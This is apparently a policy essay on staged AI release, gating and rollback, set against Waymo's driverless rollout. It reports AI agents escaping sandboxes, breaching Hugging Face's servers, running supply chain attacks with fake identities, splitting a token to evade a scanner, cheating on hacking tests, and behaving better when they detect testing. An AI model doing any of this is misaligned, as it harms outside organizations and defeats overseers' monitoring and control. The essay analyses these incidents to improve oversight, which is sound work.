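Early access can also help defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that his team had used successive Claude models to strengthen Firefox throughout the year, and that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. But he added that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on the team's measures of bug finding. The earlier rounds had clearly left many flaws for a stronger model to find, and an attacker with one could have found them too.

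The most serious objection concerns harms that nobody can undo. A company can learn from a false alarm or a wrongly deleted file, but it should find out whether its model can help someone start an epidemic before one happens. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that liability and insurance can't replace licensing and independent testing when the harm is catastrophic, because they depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards.

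A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them. OpenAI would therefore not wait for an attack before adding safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold, though it still needs tests to determine whether a model has crossed one.

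Small stages are also least informative about deliberate misuse. Suppose 1,000 verified biologists use a model for six months without incident. The developer has learned much about false alarms and ordinary errors, but very little about what a determined poisoner would do, because its verification program was designed to keep poisoners out. By contrast, Waymo's specialists can encounter a new city's pedestrians and scooter riders before the company removes the specialists from the cars.

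## Do tests at one stage predict how an AI system behaves at the next?

Tests before a release predict common faults fairly well when the new model will get much the same requests as the old one. They are less reliable for rare harms, for AI agents, and for whatever customers can do with a model after adding software. Waymo has an easier problem in some ways. It tests the combination of software and vehicle that it will put on the road, it can count miles, and it doesn't have to worry that a car will drive more safely because it has detected a test.

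### The same model in different software

A language model needs other software to work as an agent. This software, often called a harness, gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still access. Changing the harness can affect a test score as much as changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results under two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

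| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing.

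ARC Prize uses the standard harness so that it can rank developers' models fairly. But if ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, the lower score from that harness would be a poor basis for a release decision, because customers could use the better one.

Customers can make a released AI system more capable without a new release. For example, a developer might give a model one hour to find security flaws and conclude that it falls below a capability threshold. Six months later, a customer might write a harness with better memory and let the same model work for two days. The developer's release gate wouldn't apply, since the model hasn't changed. Waymo's passengers, by contrast, can't upgrade the car's computer. An AI developer can partly guard against customer upgrades by testing with the best harness it can build, leaving a margin for improvement, and testing again when harnesses improve.

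### When a test becomes too easy

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. Longer tests are expensive to build, partly because someone has to time people on jobs that last several days.

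AISI also wrongly predicted how models would perform on a hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

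Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. They don't show how much harder a network the model could have broken into, and AISI regards the results as a minimum. However, the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's. It had no security staff watching it, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

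A perfect score can still justify restricting a model, as Astra's did on ExploitBench, but it is less useful for choosing safeguards. If the next model also breaks in on all 12 attempts, the developer can't tell from the test whether the new model is slightly or vastly more capable, or whether the old safeguards are still enough.

Some parts of a test may stay useful longer than others as models improve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evasion, about the same as Sol, so the evasion category can still register improvement.

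High scores may also reflect cheating. AISI gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended solution, and all five sometimes took prohibited shortcuts or worked around the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who checks only the final answer could mistake a successful shortcut for evidence of the skill the exercise was meant to measure.

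### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better in a test because it has recognized that it is being tested. Evaluators look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers directly that it suspected a test.

Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied the effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They then tested it on 26 evaluations that differed from its training.

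According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, o3's covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after training, while signs that it recognized a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Schoen and colleagues also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. An increase of about two percentage points in awareness can't explain a fall of nearly 13 points in covert actions, unless the model often recognized tests without writing that down. The training probably did reduce covert actions, but by less than the measured drop.

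Longterm Wiki also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing tests. Stated awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with the o3 study.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found stated awareness of testing in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

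In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is, because Astra often recognized that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to run the tests.

The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* applies the same argument to the hacking test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. It argues that the situation was contrived and easy to recognize, since Astra reasoned about its grading at least half the time.

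The objection is fair but incomplete. OpenAI says most of this reasoning was about whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about the planted targets but often attacked them anyway. Recognizing a test doesn't guarantee good behavior, so some of the difference between the models may be real.

The chain of thought is also an imperfect guide to what a model has recognized. In examples published by OpenAI, models use "reward," "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. This can make it hard to tell a model that has spotted a particular test from one that generally tries to please whoever might be grading it. The second kind of model could also behave well in use, but only as long as it expects someone to check.

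### Astra in AISI's simulated attacks

AISI also tested whether a hacking agent stays within its assignment, and got the opposite ranking. Before Astra's public release, AISI gave it simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The agent could keep working on the assigned target or attempt a supply chain attack, which meant attacking outside software that might help it.

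Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Other language models simulated all the tools and responses, so nobody was harmed.

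Astra's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12%). This differs enough from 29.2% that neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the model. When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the 12% rate fell to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs).

A clearer boundary therefore prevented most of the attacks in the card's results, which supports the case for writing down an agent's domain. But in a subset of runs likely to lead to trouble, Astra considered its scope every time and still often went beyond it.

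Astra also asked for permission in 81% of cases, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the test is more informative about an agent that works alone overnight than about one whose user is watching.

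The 29.2% figure isn't a forecast of how often customers will see such attacks, for three reasons:

- AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behavior, so the test measured the model's tendencies without an important safeguard.
- AISI chose an unusually tempting situation. If one agent task in 100,000 were like it, a 29.2% rate would mean about three attacks per million tasks before any safeguards acted, but nobody knows the true share.
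- Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and may have attacked because it thought the targets were fake.

In most tests, a model that recognizes it is being tested could look safer than it is, but here recognition could make Astra look more dangerous than it is. That possibility is only partly reassuring. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behavior outside a simulation.

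There is a little evidence from real systems for Sol. AISI found that Sol had gone out of scope in one of 35 runs in July cyber tests that led to unauthorized actions against real targets. This is compatible with the simulated rate of 6.3%, which would produce about two such runs, but the tests differed and one out-of-scope run is too little evidence to confirm that rate.

OpenAI designed its own test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the planted targets were part of the test's infrastructure. AISI's targets were external software projects. Astra may have learned to respect one kind of boundary but not the other, much as Waymo's corrections for one kind of lane closure didn't cover the next kind.

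### Rates without miles or human drivers

Companies, regulators and insurers all measure driverless driving in miles, although some miles are much more dangerous than others. Jang could combine crash records from several cities because each counted crashes per mile. AI evaluators count conversations, replies, tasks or runs, and one run may contain a hundred times as much work as another. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while a chatbot can answer a question in seconds.

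The unit used to measure failure rates can change how two agents compare. Two agents might each do something seriously wrong once per 1,000 tasks. If the first takes ten actions per task and the second takes 200, they are equally safe per task, but the second is 20 times safer per action. A company choosing between them for a fixed set of jobs would care about the rate per task, while a company deciding how long to leave an agent unattended might care more about the rate per action or per hour.

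A result of zero is especially hard to interpret without a suitable unit. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave Astra no flags at the highest severity level. The 3/n rule puts the rate of such events below about one in 18,000 tasks, assuming that the tasks are representative and the monitor misses nothing. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow about 55 of them daily.

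Evaluators also often lack a human baseline. ARC Prize built one for its games by testing about 500 members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. This comparison is possible because everyone can play the same short game. It is much harder to find out how often human engineers, during ordinary work, use a password without permission or bypass a safeguard to meet a deadline.

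OpenAI therefore compares Astra mainly with its earlier models. This comparison can show whether a release is better than its predecessor, but not whether either is safe enough. Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers.

### Replaying real conversations

AI developers have some large advantages over Waymo in testing. They can run a model millions of times, record every word and action, and put a new model in exactly the same situation as an old one. Waymo can simulate a rainy intersection, but it can't repeat a real one with the same pedestrians and drivers.

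In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, tested a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies as the forecast, then counted misbehavior again in real conversations after the release.

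For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts in 20 categories. The table gives five of them, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecasts were good at separating common problems from rare ones. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

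For GPT-5.4, though, simply assuming that each problem would be as common as in the previous model worked about as well as replaying conversations. This much simpler method gave worse predictions in 11 of the 20 categories, but was no worse on average. Replaying conversations was more useful where rates changed substantially, and those changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

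The GPT-5.4 study was also only partly a test of forecasts made before release. The team registered its first predictions on March 6, 2026, improved the method after the model came out, and registered new predictions on April 20. It first looked at the results a day later, so they couldn't have influenced the new predictions.

The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the software used for the replay and the software behind ChatGPT. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This software therefore affects estimates of misbehavior as well as ability.

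Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method that replays public conversations. With conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to find some large problems, and it would give regulators a partial check that doesn't depend on the developer's records.

#### Replaying an agent's work

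Replay is harder for an agent because its actions change files, accounts and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses.

OpenAI used this method to compare Astra with Sol on the 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret credential and used it to read Slack messages. A test built around hacking might never have revealed these faults, because they occurred during ordinary work.

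Realistic tasks make a test harder to recognize, but not impossible. In the earlier study, a detector identified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. For Astra's coding tasks, the reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original work by a mix of models. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed awareness didn't remove Astra's advantage over Sol.

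Rare disasters are hard to detect even with this much data. If a failure occurs once per 10 million conversations, replaying a million gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Developers can oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but they first need some idea of which conversations are risky.

Replay therefore works best for a new model in an existing product, where people will keep asking for roughly the same things. Adding a permission or a new group of users is closer to an ODD expansion, and the old records may not contain the new hazard. For example, if the shop with the refund agent replayed old cases at its new $300 limit, those cases wouldn't include the fraudsters that limit attracts.

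## Can an AI release be held to its stage and taken back?

Staged release works only if a system under test stays in the test. Robotaxis mostly do, since a car being tested in Phoenix may crash there but won't leave for another city. But in 2026, several AI agents got out of the environments developers had built to contain them and reached the computers of organizations that had no part in the test. Developers can usually shut a model off afterwards if they control every copy, but that doesn't undo what it has already done.

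### How OpenAI's agents left their test

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory had its own internet connection, and many sandboxes shared it.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May 12, 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. By May 26, some were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

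OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, security staff traced an alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

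The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, known as a flag, as proof. Some agents looked for help at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories between July 10 and 13.

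METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check.

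METR's findings are good evidence about the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, though they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the report is little help in judging why staff let the run continue in June.

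Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected it to the attack the next day, nine days after its agents had first broken into Hugging Face's servers.

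A configuration error can let an agent out without a clever exploit. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had reached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That number doesn't measure the incidents' severity, but it suggests that Hugging Face wasn't an isolated case.

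A robotaxi's boundary is partly physical, and a car that crosses it is easy to see. An agent's boundary is software, so a hacking evaluation tests the same skill the agent would need to escape.

### Testing and internal use need their own gates

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even the strictest review before public release would not have examined it.

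The prototype also had fewer safeguards than a public product. Waymo starts with a specialist at the wheel, but OpenAI first tested models without the protections it planned to add for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

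Evaluators have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test, because they can't find out how well a model hacks if a classifier blocks every attempt. But this doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts someone when the agents go outside their task. OpenAI had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, but even an hour's warning would have been useful.

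OpenAI's written policies only partly cover internal stages. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies to its released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might get around human oversight. Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models like Astra, the rule covers any use with tools.

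A gate for an internal stage could work like one for a release. Before an evaluation starts, someone would write down which networks the agents can reach, which passwords they hold, whether they share any service with other agents, and who is monitoring them. Asking about shared services would have been particularly useful here, because Artifactory was shared by design. A small team running a harmless arithmetic test would need less review than a team running thousands of hacking agents for days.

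### Taking a model back

Developers and the US government reversed decisions several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could act quickly because they ran the models on computers they controlled. A company can't do the same once it has published a model.

| What someone stopped | Who ordered it | How long it lasted | What changed before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI | Ended some weeks before July 20 | New tests, more training and a monitor that can pause a session |
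| Public use of Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | 18 days until the government lifted the order | A stricter classifier |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, August | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Tighter security and more monitoring |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, September | OpenAI | 11 days | Fixes to flaws that test agents had found |
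| Use of published weights | Nobody can enforce it | | |

#### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees access to a model that can work on one problem for days, then withdrawing that access. The model had been working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules required a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted its work on GitHub. On another task, it split a password-like token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

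OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because splitting a string in two looks harmless unless the reviewer also sees the pieces being rejoined. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let it continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior. OpenAI then restored limited access.

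OpenAI judged the failures that the monitor missed to be minor, but one was minor partly by luck. While trying to clear some stuck programs, the model issued a command that would have killed every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

This is a good example of a small stage working as intended, since few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw it. But OpenAI couldn't withdraw the upload. Although it quickly closed the GitHub submission, six later record entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Spreading a trick for training small models did no harm, but a working exploit or a customer's data could have spread the same way.

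The new monitoring covered internal use but left the evaluation stage exposed, as the Hugging Face evaluations ran without monitors of the model's reasoning. OpenAI published its account on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

#### Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's June order to block foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

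A developer can restrict a model only by attributes its systems can detect. Waymo knows which road each car is on, so it can suspend freeway service and keep operating in the city. Anthropic would have needed to verify users' nationalities to impose the narrower restriction. To be able to withdraw a model from one group of users, developers need a way to identify that group before an emergency.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If so, an attacker gained little from the bypass, and shutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users was excessive.

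Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. The government's side is harder to assess because the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials may have worried less about the particular flaws than about what else the bypass would allow. Government researchers later tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

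Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. That result is good evidence that the classifier stops the reported method, but weaker evidence that it will stop the next one. Waymo's fixes for closed freeway lanes had the same weakness.

Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a standard way to rate such bypasses. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could prevent a repeat of June's disagreement between the company and the government over whether the finding was serious. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low for added ability, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

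#### OpenAI's training pauses

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the attack and of models derived from it. Finding every copy took time, even inside one company. OpenAI had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

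OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the pause had lasted two weeks and that the largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* post.

OpenAI has also ended its September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used.

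OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, which the agents in July spent days looking for. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

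OpenAI deserves some credit for starting these pauses itself, even though they significantly set back its research. But it also decided when they ended, and it announced the October restart three weeks afterwards. Waymo, by contrast, can't return to California's freeways until the DMV has reviewed its corrections. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address an incident's causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a problem for a company that wants to restart in 11 days. A narrower check of the fixes could be much quicker.

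#### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights can later remove the file from its website, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have one, and any of them can share it again.

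Most of the measures that brought Fable 5 back would also be useless for a model that runs on other people's computers. A classifier on the developer's computers can't screen requests to that model. If the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, each copy will refuse them too, but anyone who has a copy can often remove the refusals with a little further training.

A release that cannot be taken back has an advantage for users. The June order cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their software, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. That independence is valuable if governments suspend models on weak evidence, but it is a serious drawback if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons.

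A developer can still release a model in stages by serving it from its own computers first and publishing the weights last. Hosted use would reveal common errors, but it would mostly test the model with its safeguards in place. Because the developer could not take the weights back to correct a mistake, it would also need to test a version trained not to refuse before publishing, and to allow for better tools that customers might build around the model in later years.

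### What is an agent's minimal risk condition?

A car usually reaches its minimal risk condition by parking. Where an AI agent can safely stop depends on which step of the job it has reached, so the people who design the job have to build safe stopping points into it.

When a payment fails partway, the shop's refund agent freezes the case until a person checks it. An agent with a long list of suppliers to pay can avoid most of these delays if each payment has a unique number and the payment system rejects any number it has already processed. The agent can then stop anywhere in the list and restart without paying a supplier twice.

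Moving data takes more planning. Suppose an agent is transferring 40,000 patient records to a clinic's new computer system. If it deletes each original as it goes, stopping halfway leaves doctors searching two incomplete systems. If it copies everything, checks the copies and only then switches the clinic over, it can stop at any time before the switch and leave the old system complete. After the switch, going back gets harder as staff enter new prescriptions and test results, so the agent should ask a person for approval before switching.

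These arrangements assume that the agent is doing its assigned job. If an agent is attacking another company's servers, something outside the agent has to stop it immediately, even in the middle of a step. Ending the program isn't enough, because other agents can use the access it leaves behind. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had found key material left over from previous attacks and used it to regain administrator access.

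A stopped agent is therefore in a safe state only when its passwords and keys no longer work, someone knows what it changed, and a person can complete or undo any unfinished step. Reaching that state could take seconds for a simple office task, but for the July agents it required rebuilding several systems.

#### Who stops the agent, and how soon?

OpenAI now has automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a clear improvement on June, when staff linked an alert to agents misusing Artifactory but let the run continue.

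Thirty minutes is still a long time for a group of agents. At their average rate, the agents on the July message board would have exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. That makes sense for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. Stopping an agent while it moves a hospital's records would be riskier, so an automatic stop needs a rule for whether to cut the agent off or let it finish its current step.

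OpenAI is also training its models to stop by themselves. It now uses automated graders to assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and rewards the agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem in July. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

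Nobody can always tell which tasks are impossible. METR notes, for example, that it isn't easy to tell whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. If graders reward stopping too generously, agents may give up on work that is merely hard, but if they reward it too little, agents will keep looking for a workaround. Training agents to stop should make trouble less frequent, but a company would still want an outside control for any agent that doesn't.

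#### Planning a rollback before release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that developers should prepare for withdrawal before they release a model. They borrowed from how security teams plan for cyberattacks, and described corrections ranging from restricting certain users or functions to shutting the model down. They recommended that developers keep control of access, have a team ready to carry out the plan, and establish with their business customers that such corrections are allowed. They acknowledged that developers would largely be unable to enforce these restrictions on models with published weights.

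The 2026 suspensions support most of this advice. Anthropic kept control of access and complied with the order the same day, but it had no way to restrict access only partially. It left its other models running, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. That fallback is tolerable for a chatbot, but an agent that changes models halfway through a long job may do the rest of it worse. A customer's plan should therefore specify which jobs can continue on the older model and which should wait for a person.

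Drills would take little effort to add. A developer could withdraw one permission from a small group of test accounts and see how many of their agents stop cleanly. If a tenth of them leave work half finished, it is better to find out in a drill than during an attack.

### Should the gate come before training?

In September, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed safety cases for development, including training, and for deployment.

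July's events strongly support an early gate. The message board first appeared during training in May, before the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. A review between training and internal use would have come after the first escapes.

An early safety case is harder to write, however. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case is about a system in a given context. Before training, the developer can't test the finished model's behavior, because the model doesn't exist yet, but can describe the context: the sandbox, its connections, the monitors and the people who can stop the run. The safety case therefore has to argue mainly that the training environment would contain a misbehaving model, and it has to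 assume a model somewhat more capable than the last one.

Such an argument might not have prevented the escape. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about. Reviewers in April could well have accepted the claim that the agents were isolated from each other and from the internet.

The safety case would have been more useful a few weeks later. If OpenAI had written that the run was safe because the agents couldn't communicate, the first note on the message board would have contradicted its reason for allowing the run. Staff who saw the board in May, or linked it to an alert in June, would have had grounds to stop the run without first proving that something terrible was about to happen. For this to work, a developer has to list the observations that would invalidate its argument and give the people who monitor the run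 the authority to halt it.

The proposal is a modest commitment so far, because OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration. A safety case that only the company checks would also share the weakness of Waymo's internal review. The October restart would have been a good time for an outsider to check one. OpenAI had attacked its own defenses, repaired the flaws it found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, which is much of the evidence an early safety case would need.
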